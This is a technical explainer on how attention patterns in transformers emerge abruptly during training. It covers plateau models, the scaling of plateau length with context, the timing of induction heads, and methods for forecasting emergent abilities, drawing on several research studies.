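At the start of training, a head spreads its attention almost evenly. If the context has 1,000 tokens and only one matters for the prediction, that token contributes about a thousandth of the head's output. Training changes each parameter according to how much a small change in it would reduce the loss. The relevant token barely affects what later layers receive, so those layers learn very slowly how to use it. Until they can, attending to it more would hardly reduce the loss, so the head also learns very slowly where to attend.

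Both parts learn slowly at first, but progress in either one strengthens the learning signal for the other, so learning accelerates. The loss curve shows a plateau, where the loss barely falls, followed by a sudden drop.

In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) designed a task to study this process. The model receives T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and must multiply the last token by a fixed matrix. It has to learn both which token matters and what the matrix is. They used a very simple model, with one learned attention score per position and one learned matrix, and derived equations for how the scores and the matrix change during training.

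### A minimal model

The equations below are a further simplification that does not appear in their paper. They leave out the noise from irrelevant tokens and cover only the early phase, before the model's answers approach the target. Let a be the attention weight on the relevant token, which starts at 1/T, and let w be the strength with which the model uses that token, which starts at 0. With time measured in suitable units,

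dw/dt = a

da/dt = a²w

The model learns to use the token at a rate proportional to the attention the token gets. That attention grows only once w is above zero, so the model has to start learning to use the token first. Both factors of a in the second equation come from the softmax, because raising a token's score hardly changes a weight that is close to zero. The score therefore gets a weak learning signal, and the resulting change in the score has little effect on the weight.

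Dividing the second equation by the first gives da/dw = aw, so

a = (1/T) × e^(w²/2)

Putting this into the first equation gives the time needed to reach any value of w. It is T multiplied by the area under the curve e^(−u²/2) between 0 and w. That area never exceeds √(π/2), or about 1.25, so a and w shoot up as t approaches 1.25T. For T = 1,000:

| Attention weight a | Strength of use w | Time elapsed |
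|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.002 | 1.18 | 954 |
| 0.01 | 2.15 | 1,213 |
| 0.1 | 3.03 | 1,250 |

Attention takes 1,213 time units to rise from 0.001 to 0.01 and only about 37 more to reach 0.1. With a checkpoint every 100 units, a researcher would find a weight of 0.008 at 1,200 and well over 0.1 at 1,300.

The jump is not just an effect of plotting a softmax weight. The logarithm of a rises by 0.7 in the first 954 units and by 2.3 in the last 37, so learning really does accelerate. (The equations stop being accurate soon afterwards, since a can't exceed 1.)

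### How long the plateau lasts

In the time units that Zucchet and colleagues use, the minimal model predicts a plateau of about 1.25 × T × √d. They fitted a formula to simulations of their own simple model and got

plateau length = 1.51 × T^0.99 × d^0.49

when the relevant token occurs once. The exponents are almost exactly the same. The constants needn't match, because the researchers counted the plateau as over when the loss had fallen to a fifth of its starting value.

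Real transformers also showed a plateau and a sudden drop, but the exponents changed with the optimizer, the architecture and the details of the task. The table shows how much longer the plateau became when the context doubled, calculated from the researchers' fitted exponents:

| Model and task | Exponent of T | Effect of doubling the context |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 0.99 | 2.0 times as long |
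| Two-layer transformer | 0.80 | 1.7 times |
| One-layer transformer | 0.57 | 1.5 times |
| One-layer transformer, plain gradient descent instead of Adam | 1.07 | 2.1 times |
| Transformer, relevant token always in the same position | about 0.3 | 1.2 times |

On the hardest versions of the task, plain gradient descent took almost 100 times as long as Adam. The last row suggests that a head finds a token by its position more easily than by its content. This may be one reason previous-token heads form so early and reliably in Pythia, though the experiment did not test language models.

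Patterns that depend on each other take longer still. Zucchet and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to recall a token's partner from a list of token pairs in the context, a task that calls for an induction head. Doubling the number of pairs made the plateau about 4.8 times as long. The two attention patterns that make up an induction head appeared together in a single jump. The researchers suggest that context length matters so much because the model has to learn both patterns at once, but they have not tested this.

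### Repetition

If the relevant token appears B times in the context, uniform attention gives it B times as much weight from the start. In the simple model, this makes the plateau about B times shorter.

Repetition across training examples also shortens the plateau. Suppose the relevant token is one particular token with probability p, and otherwise random. The model quickly learns to handle the repeated token, which increases attention to the right position and so speeds up learning for all other tokens. The theory predicts that the plateau shrinks by a factor of √(p²d + (1 − p)²). With d = 64 and p = 0.5, it would be about a quarter as long.

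On the recall task, repetition within the context cut the time before learning to as little as a quarter, and repetition across examples cut it to as little as half, even when the test examples contained no repetition. But with too much repetition, the models learned a shortcut, choosing the most frequent partner instead of looking up the right one. This often works because the queried token usually appears several times, and so does its partner.

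Names and phrases often recur in ordinary text, so language models may escape some plateaus much sooner than a calculation based on a single relevant token would predict.

### What changes during the plateau

An earlier experiment linked a sudden drop in the loss to attention. In *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024) trained a BERT model to fill in missing entries in tables of numbers. At first the model copied the placeholder for each missing entry. Then the loss dropped suddenly, and the attention heads changed to patterns that suited the task.

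Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for hidden progress before such a drop. In their main task, a small transformer receives 16 numbers and must output the first number, then the sum of each neighbouring pair, with sums wrapping around to 0 at 17. If the input begins 5, 14, 3, the output begins 5, 2, 0.

The model soon learned to copy the first number but then mostly repeated a single number. The loss barely fell between steps 50 and 150, but the share of attention on the right tokens rose noticeably, and the loss dropped suddenly afterwards.

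The researchers then changed the attention weights during training. Multiplying the weights on the correct tokens by 10 shortened the plateau, while multiplying them by 0.5 or 0.2 lengthened it. They also found that new models given the embeddings and attention patterns of a fully trained model learned the remaining parts quickly, without a real plateau, but that models given its MLP instead still had one.

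The minimal model has the same asymmetry, though this may seem odd if learning attention and learning to use it depend on each other. When all the attention is on the right token from the start, w reaches 3 in 3 time units, but attention that starts at 0.001 needs 330 units to reach 0.1 even with w fixed at 3.

Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which omits the softmax, in their main experiments to rule out the softmax as the cause of the plateau. They found similar results with softmax attention. So the softmax isn't the only cause, though it can worsen the slow start, as it does in the minimal model. Zucchet and colleagues note that networks without attention can also learn abruptly when the contributions of successive layers multiply each other.

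Gopalani and Hu also found signs of the same early stage in language models. In OLMo-2 7B, hidden states at different positions were nearly parallel at step 150, with an average similarity of 0.93 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. By step 600 the average had fallen to 0.43. Early Pythia checkpoints behaved similarly and often repeated one token. This stage ends long before most of the abilities discussed so far appear, so its presence is only weak evidence that slow attention learning causes later plateaus in language models.

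### Context length and sparsity

Baherwani and colleagues followed their patching experiments in Pythia with two artificial tasks. Unlike ordinary text, these tasks have a single correct attention pattern.

In the first task, which the researchers call a linear map, the model receives 16 random bits and must produce 16 more. Each output bit shows whether the number of ones among three particular input bits is odd or even. A one-layer transformer learned the output bits in a different order with each random seed, and its loss fell in a series of sudden drops. During one drop that the researchers examined closely, two heads shifted together from spreading their attention almost evenly to focusing it on the relevant bits.

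When the researchers raised the attention scores of the relevant bits, the model learned the whole task smoothly and almost immediately. The difficult part was therefore finding those bits, not working out whether the count was odd or even.

They also varied how many input bits mattered. With 8 input bits, the model could learn every version of the task. With 16, it had the most trouble when about half of them mattered. With 32, it almost always failed to learn the task within 10,000 steps, except when only one bit or all of them mattered. Attention to a single bit is the sparsest case and one of the easiest, so sparsity alone doesn't make a pattern hard to learn.

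The number of possible combinations may explain this better. There are 560 ways to choose 3 bits out of 16, 12,870 ways to choose 8, and one way to choose all 16. Attending to only some of the relevant bits also doesn't improve accuracy. A model that attends to two of three still has to guess, because the third can change the answer.

The second task uses cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the row above. The attention pattern is simple, but longer rows made the plateau longer and the drop more abrupt. With 512 cells per row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers raised the attention scores of the relevant cells, the plateau lasted about 100 steps regardless of row length.

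Longer rows also meant fewer examples in each training batch, because the researchers fixed the number of tokens per batch. This could have slowed learning too, but the plateau stayed short and constant with the added attention scores, which suggests that the smaller number of examples wasn't the main problem. The number of possible rules and colours had little effect on the plateau unless the task became too hard to learn.

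### A jump in the amount of data

A model's final attention pattern can also change abruptly with the amount of training data. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of this change for a single head that learns to copy the previous token, the first step of the usual induction mechanism.

A Bayesian analysis assigns each attention pattern a probability based on how well it fits the training sequences and how likely it was before any data. Uniform attention is more likely than copying beforehand, so it remains more probable when there are few sequences. As the number of sequences grows, copying's better fit eventually outweighs this advantage.

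With softmax attention, the change is a first-order phase transition, a jump between two distinct states, as when water freezes. Spreading attention evenly and copying are separate optima, and the most probable pattern switches from the first to the second at about 300 training sequences, where the loss also drops abruptly. The number of training sequences needed for the switch grows roughly as L × (ln L)² when the sequence length L is large.

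With linear attention, the head initially contributes nothing. It then begins to attend evenly to the whole sequence through a second-order transition, in which a quantity grows continuously from zero past a threshold. With more data, the head gradually shifts to copying. Networks trained with Adam closely matched both predictions, although for linear attention the researchers reported only the runs that reached the best solution.

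Lavie and colleagues compare finished models trained on different amounts of data, while Gopalani and Hu follow one model from step to step. The finding by Lavie and colleagues may therefore be compatible with the abrupt learning that Gopalani and Hu saw with linear attention, although the two seem to conflict. Comparing only finished models also limits the claim by Lavie and colleagues that copying with softmax attention arrives with no warning. Even if a model with slightly too little data shows no sign of copying, a model with enough data might show gradual progress during training.

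### Grammatical attention in BERT

BERT, which learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides, provides evidence from ordinary text. Some of its heads attend from a word to a grammatically related one, such as from a noun to the adjective that describes it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained BERT with three random seeds and measured how often the best heads picked out the correct related word.

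In all three runs, this measure jumped during a steep drop in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The learning rate had stopped increasing at 10,000 steps, so its schedule is an unlikely cause. Shortly after the attention pattern formed, the models began to improve at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous metrics or plotted the results against the size of the model's weights instead of training steps.

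To test whether the pattern mattered, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised attention to grammatical neighbours. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

| Attention to grammatical neighbours | Loss on hidden words | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
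| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the attention pattern prevented the sudden improvement in grammar, which is good evidence that the improvement depended on the pattern. But the models still scored much higher than the 50 per cent that guessing would give, so they must have had other ways to judge many of the sentences.

Encouraging grammatical attention lowered the loss early on but made the model worse later, whereas in the artificial tasks, pushing attention towards the apparent answer simply helped. Chen and colleagues argue that grammatical attention competes with another useful strategy, which appears at about 6,000 steps when they suppress grammatical attention. Brief suppression lets the model benefit from that strategy and still develop grammatical attention, though the advantage fades with longer training. When suppression lasted too long, the jump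 did not occur.

### From artificial tasks to language models

The artificial tasks give good reason to expect a plateau when a prediction depends on a few tokens in a long context. They are a poor guide to how long that plateau will last in a large language model, since even changing the optimizer alters the scaling exponents. Most of the evidence also concerns jumps during training rather than with model size. Zucchet and colleagues say it is unclear whether emergence in large models comes from longer training, greater capacity or both.

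Ordinary text could also be easier to learn from than these tasks, because a model can first learn a pattern in short, repetitive passages and later apply it over longer distances. The examples in the artificial tasks are all about equally hard. Baherwani and colleagues add that their tasks involve position-based patterns, and that content-based patterns, such as induction, may behave differently.

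They also ran a small test of whether training on artificial data carries over to text. They trained 160-million-parameter models on either nested brackets or sequences generated by neural cellular automata, and then on ordinary text. These models learned to complete a repeated word earlier than models trained only on text, even counting the extra training tokens, but did not consistently learn to continue numbered lists earlier. The result is preliminary because the test used only four seeds and results varied widely between runs.

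### Why more heads might help

Baherwani and colleagues found that models with more heads reached a lower loss on both artificial tasks. They suggest that each head searches for the right pattern independently, as in the earlier calculation of success rates.

In the minimal model, having more heads could also make discovery earlier. A head that starts with an attention weight of a₀ on the relevant token escapes at a time of about 1.25/a₀, so a head that starts at 0.002 instead of 0.001 needs half as long. With more heads, the highest starting weight is likely to be larger. The timing would also vary between seeds because the starting weights do.

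Adding heads normally makes a model wider, so the researchers also kept the width at 128 and divided it among different numbers of heads. A model with 128 heads of one dimension each still learned the linear map quickly. It learned cellular automata much more slowly than models with fewer, larger heads did, probably because each head needs enough dimensions to hold information about the rule.

Other evidence gives less support to the idea that heads search independently. Zucchet and colleagues found that the plateau grew about 12 per cent longer each time they doubled the number of heads, although they didn't adjust the learning rate for each model. On their recall task, all heads in a layer developed similar attention to the relevant tokens, which suggests that they learned together. The linear map requires 16 different patterns, one for each output bit, so extra heads might help there because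 the patterns can be divided among them, rather than because they search more widely.

The benefit may also depend on the pattern. In experiments by Aoyama and colleagues, larger models learned to copy number sequences earlier but did not form induction heads any earlier.

Larger models usually have more layers too, which can make a pattern harder to learn. Baherwani and colleagues varied the depth while keeping the width and the number of heads per layer fixed. One layer was enough for the linear map, but models with 8 or 12 layers failed to learn it in 10,000 steps. On cellular automata with many possible rules, one layer was not enough, and each increase in depth improved the result.

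## Predicting when a pattern will appear

Power laws fitted to artificial tasks suggest that researchers might be able to use the training set-up alone to calculate when an attention pattern will form. In language models, the best such forecast is for induction heads. It is harder to forecast what share of training runs will acquire a pattern, and harder still to forecast a pattern that nobody has described yet.

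### A formula for induction heads

Aoyama and colleagues found that two settings largely determine when induction heads form. One is the batch size B, the number of sequences a model processes before each update of its parameters. The other is the context length C, in tokens. According to their formula, induction heads start to form after

N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

training tokens, where e^13.26 is about 574,000. Each update uses B × C tokens, so dividing N by B × C gives the number of updates.

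| | Small batch | Large batch (as in Pythia) |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size B | 16 | 1,024 |
| Context length C | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| B^0.63 | 5.74 | 78.8 |
| C^0.38 | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Training tokens N | 46 million | 820 million |
| Updates | 2,800 | 390 |

The model with the large batch needs 18 times as many tokens to form induction heads, but only a seventh as many updates. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form later when training is measured in tokens, but earlier when it is measured in updates. If a developer used larger batches for larger models, induction heads would form after more tokens in those models, even if size itself had no effect.

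The formula gives the step at which the prefix-matching score starts to rise, which is before the heads are strong. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight segments (flat, rising, flat) to each curve of the score and took the point where the first two meet as the start. This may be why the formula gives about step 390 for Pythia, while Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000.

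The researchers fitted the formula to 35 finished runs: 29 of their own, with 50 to 350 million parameters, and six Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens correlated at 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers contain the factor B × C, which varies about 4,000-fold between runs. In a stricter check, the researchers repeatedly set aside seven runs, fitted the formula to the other 28, and predicted the number of updates for the seven. The formula explained 77 to 93 per cent of the variation. That is a good result for a formula with two inputs, but the runs they set aside were similar to the others, and they did not publish a forecast for a new model before training it.

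The exponents are given to two decimal places, but they are less certain than that. Aoyama and colleagues repeated some runs with three seeds. The start varied by only about 2 to 16 per cent between seeds, but fitting the formula to these runs alone changes the two predictions in the table to about 57 million and 690 million tokens.

The formula may also fail for long contexts. A longer context gives the model more tokens per update and more repetition to learn from, but also more irrelevant tokens to search through. In runs with contexts of up to 4,096 tokens, the researchers saw signs that the harder search eventually outweighs the benefits and delays the heads, as it does in the artificial tasks of Zucchet and colleagues. The researchers call this explanation plausible but not established. The formula also has no term for the learning rate, which was the same in all the models they trained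 themselves.

### Does model size matter?

Aoyama and colleagues found that model size, between 50 million and 7 billion parameters, had no significant effect on the number of updates needed before the pattern appears. Their best estimate is that a model ten times larger needs almost exactly the same number, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 26 per cent fewer to 33 per cent more. For a model a hundred times larger, it runs from 45 per cent fewer to 78 per cent more. The data therefore rule out a very large effect but not a moderate one. Above 350 million parameters, all the evidence comes from Pythia models, which share one batch size and one context length.

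Baherwani and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger Pythia models learned copying and similar tasks earlier on average. Aoyama and colleagues mainly tracked the strongest head and recorded when its score began to rise, while Baherwani and colleagues recorded when the model first ranked the correct token highest on one prompt. Induction heads could start forming at the same time in small and large models but lead to correct answers sooner in the large ones.

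This can't be the whole explanation, because Aoyama and colleagues also found that size had no significant effect on when the model as a whole began to rank the correct token first on repeated random tokens, although the interval was wider.

The difference between the tasks probably matters more. By the formula, every Pythia model starts to form induction heads near step 390, but the smaller models learned to copy the number sequence at points scattered across 143,000 steps, if at all. Most of the delay therefore comes after induction heads have started to form. This suggests that the number task also requires something else, which larger models acquire sooner.

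The number of seeds is a less likely explanation. Aoyama and colleagues had only one run of each Pythia size, so chance could have hidden a trend, but the timing of induction heads varied little between the seeds they did compare. Measuring the prefix-matching score and the number task in the same fifty Pythia runs would show whether size affects only one of them.

### Repetition in the training text

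Training text with too little repetition may produce no induction heads at all. Aoyama and colleagues describe repetition with two quantities. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Reliability is how often the token after such a repeat is also the same as before. Take the sentence

the cat saw the dog and the cat ran

Three of its nine words are repeats (two of "the" and one of "cat"), so the frequency is 0.33. Only one of the three repeats, the "the" in the second "the cat", is followed by the same word as before, so the reliability is also 0.33.

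The researchers generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web pages and trained 60 two-layer models, each on a different combination of frequency and reliability. They then fitted a boundary between the combinations that produced induction heads and those that did not:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

| Frequency | Reliability at the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.89 |
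| 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 |

Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 contains as many repeated pairs as text with the two values swapped, but only the first produced induction heads. In the second, copying whatever followed last time would be wrong nine times out of ten.

Repetition alone did not always produce the attention pattern. In another experiment, the researchers generated text in which each token was independent of the one before, then added repetition. No head developed the usual pattern, even when the repetition had a frequency and reliability of 0.9, although the researchers found signs of copying on other measures.

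The boundary doesn't hold for ordinary text. In 64-token passages of CC-100, the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used for their main experiments, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. At that frequency, the boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30, but models trained on such passages still formed induction heads. One possible reason is that repetition was spread evenly in the artificial text but is concentrated in certain words and passages in real text, so text with a low average can still contain many reliable repeats.

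In an experiment on real text, induction heads did not form when the researchers selected passages so that only 30 per cent contained a repeated pair. With more repetition, the heads formed and their scores rose faster, but the time at which they started forming didn't clearly change. Repetition seems to affect whether the heads form and how quickly they strengthen, while batch size and context length affect when they start.

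### A signal in a head's outputs

The formula applies to one pattern. Xu proposes a more general signal, the participation ratio, which measures how varied a head's outputs are:

1. Run the model on the 2,000 random sequences from the study of attention sinks and record the head's output at the second occurrence of each repeated token. This gives a table with 2,000 rows.
2. Use a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which the outputs lie. Square each singular value and divide it by the sum of the squares to get that direction's share, pᵢ.
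3. Calculate the participation ratio as e^(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The result is roughly the number of directions that the outputs use. It is 1 if they all lie along one direction, 4 if they use four directions equally, and about 2.6 if the four shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A low value means that the head's output hardly changes with the text, except in strength.

Xu followed a head in the fifth layer of Pythia 1B that became the model's most selective induction head. The cut-off for an induction head is again a selectivity of 50.

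| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.3 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |
| 300 billion | 28.3 | 181.6 |

The participation ratio had risen tenfold by about 0.5 billion tokens, and the head was first recorded above the cut-off at 6.3 billion. Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead, but the true lead is probably shorter because the series has no checkpoint between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens. In a separate measurement in the same paper, Xu found a head in this model with an induction selectivity of 125 at about 2.1 billion tokens. If it was the same head, the lead was at most fourfold. The participation ratio also halved between the second and third checkpoints, so anyone following it during training might have concluded that the head had stopped specialising.

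The signal can't show which pattern will form, because it measures how varied the outputs are, not where the head attends. Heads that became attention sinks also showed an early rise. For previous-token heads, the signal gave no warning because it appeared at the same checkpoint as the pattern. To identify a pattern, Xu has to measure attention to particular tokens, which works only once the pattern has begun to form.

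Xu also worked backwards from ten heads that were induction heads at the end of training. To judge how well the signal predicts a pattern, one would have to record every early rise in the participation ratio and count how many led to one.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu used the signal without knowing the relevant heads in advance. Six 51-million-parameter models, trained from different seeds, learned to repeat a code word from earlier in a story. The signal picked out a different set of heads in each run. In one run, ablating the four selected heads lowered accuracy from 84 to 15 per cent, while ablating four others in the same layer had no effect. But the participation ratio rose at about the same time as accuracy, so it located the heads but did not predict when they would appear. It also missed some heads that mattered. In another run, ablating the selected heads lowered accuracy from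 53 to 27 per cent, and ablating four unselected heads lowered it to 25 per cent.

### Forecasting abilities by fine-tuning

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) forecast abilities rather than attention heads. Fine-tuning means training a finished model or a checkpoint further on examples of one task. They found that a model that does no better than guessing when prompted may do better after fine-tuning, and that more examples allow even weaker models to succeed.

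Like Du and colleagues, they plot performance against the pretraining loss L instead of model size. They assume that performance improves in a straight line once L falls below a threshold E. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = k × (ln D)^m + c

The researchers estimate the constants k, m and c by fine-tuning weak models on different amounts of data. They then set D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. If, for example, k = 0.05, m = 1 and c = 1.7, the threshold is a loss of 2.05 with 1,000 fine-tuning examples, 1.98 with 250 and 1.78 with five. A model would therefore need to reach a loss of 1.78 before it could do the task from a five-example prompt alone.

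To test this, Snell and colleagues used checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted the formula to the smallest model, which was at or close to guessing on four benchmarks, and compared the predicted thresholds with those in the larger models. All four predictions were within 0.1 nats. The researchers then left out the later checkpoints to see how early they could make a successful prediction:

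| Benchmark | Task | Extra training compute the forecast could span |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Maths word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

These were tests on past data, since the larger models already existed, but the formula did not use those models' results. Snell and colleagues compared several versions of their method on the same four benchmarks, so the chosen version may look better than it would on a new task. The predictions also covered a short range. Snell and colleagues note that OpenAI had predicted performance across a thousandfold increase in compute, but for abilities that its smaller models already had to some degree.

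Snell and colleagues made one forecast with no larger model to check it against. LLaMA 2 solved almost none of the programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, even with 70 billion parameters. They predicted that it would start to solve them at about 325 billion, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Later models from other families can't be used to test this, because the forecast assumes the same training data. The predicted threshold was only 0.15 nats of loss beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, so an error of 0.1 nats, which would count as a success on the other benchmarks, could change the predicted size a great deal.

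Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning moves the threshold. It might speed up a change inside the model or bring out an ability that was already there. They did not examine attention heads, so a correct forecast would not show that a new attention pattern had formed. Comparing attention in the fine-tuned weak models and the prompted strong ones could show whether both use the same patterns.

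### Success rates and unknown patterns

None of these methods predicts what share of runs will succeed. Baherwani et al. and Zhao et al. counted successes after training, but did not use the counts to predict the rate at a new model size. One could try this with the earlier calculation, which assumes that each head independently has the same chance of learning a pattern. If 3 of 10 runs succeed with 48 heads, the calculation predicts a success rate of 94 per cent with 384 heads. But 3 successes in 10 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, so the prediction for the larger model could be anywhere from 43 to nearly 100 per cent. A useful forecast would need many more small runs and evidence that heads learn the pattern independently.

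Forecasting an unknown pattern is a different problem, because all these methods require researchers to know what to look for. The induction formula needs a score for the pattern, and fine-tuning needs examples of the task. Extrapolating outlier features from perplexity, as Dettmers suggests, also requires someone to have found them first.

The participation ratio comes closest to predicting a pattern, since it can flag a head before anyone has identified what the head does. In Pythia 410M, Xu found that 15 of the 80 heads with the strongest signal over training matched none of six known patterns. Some might follow a pattern nobody has described, but others may have no clear pattern. In a model with 124 million parameters, the two unmatched heads among the top 30 spread their attention widely.
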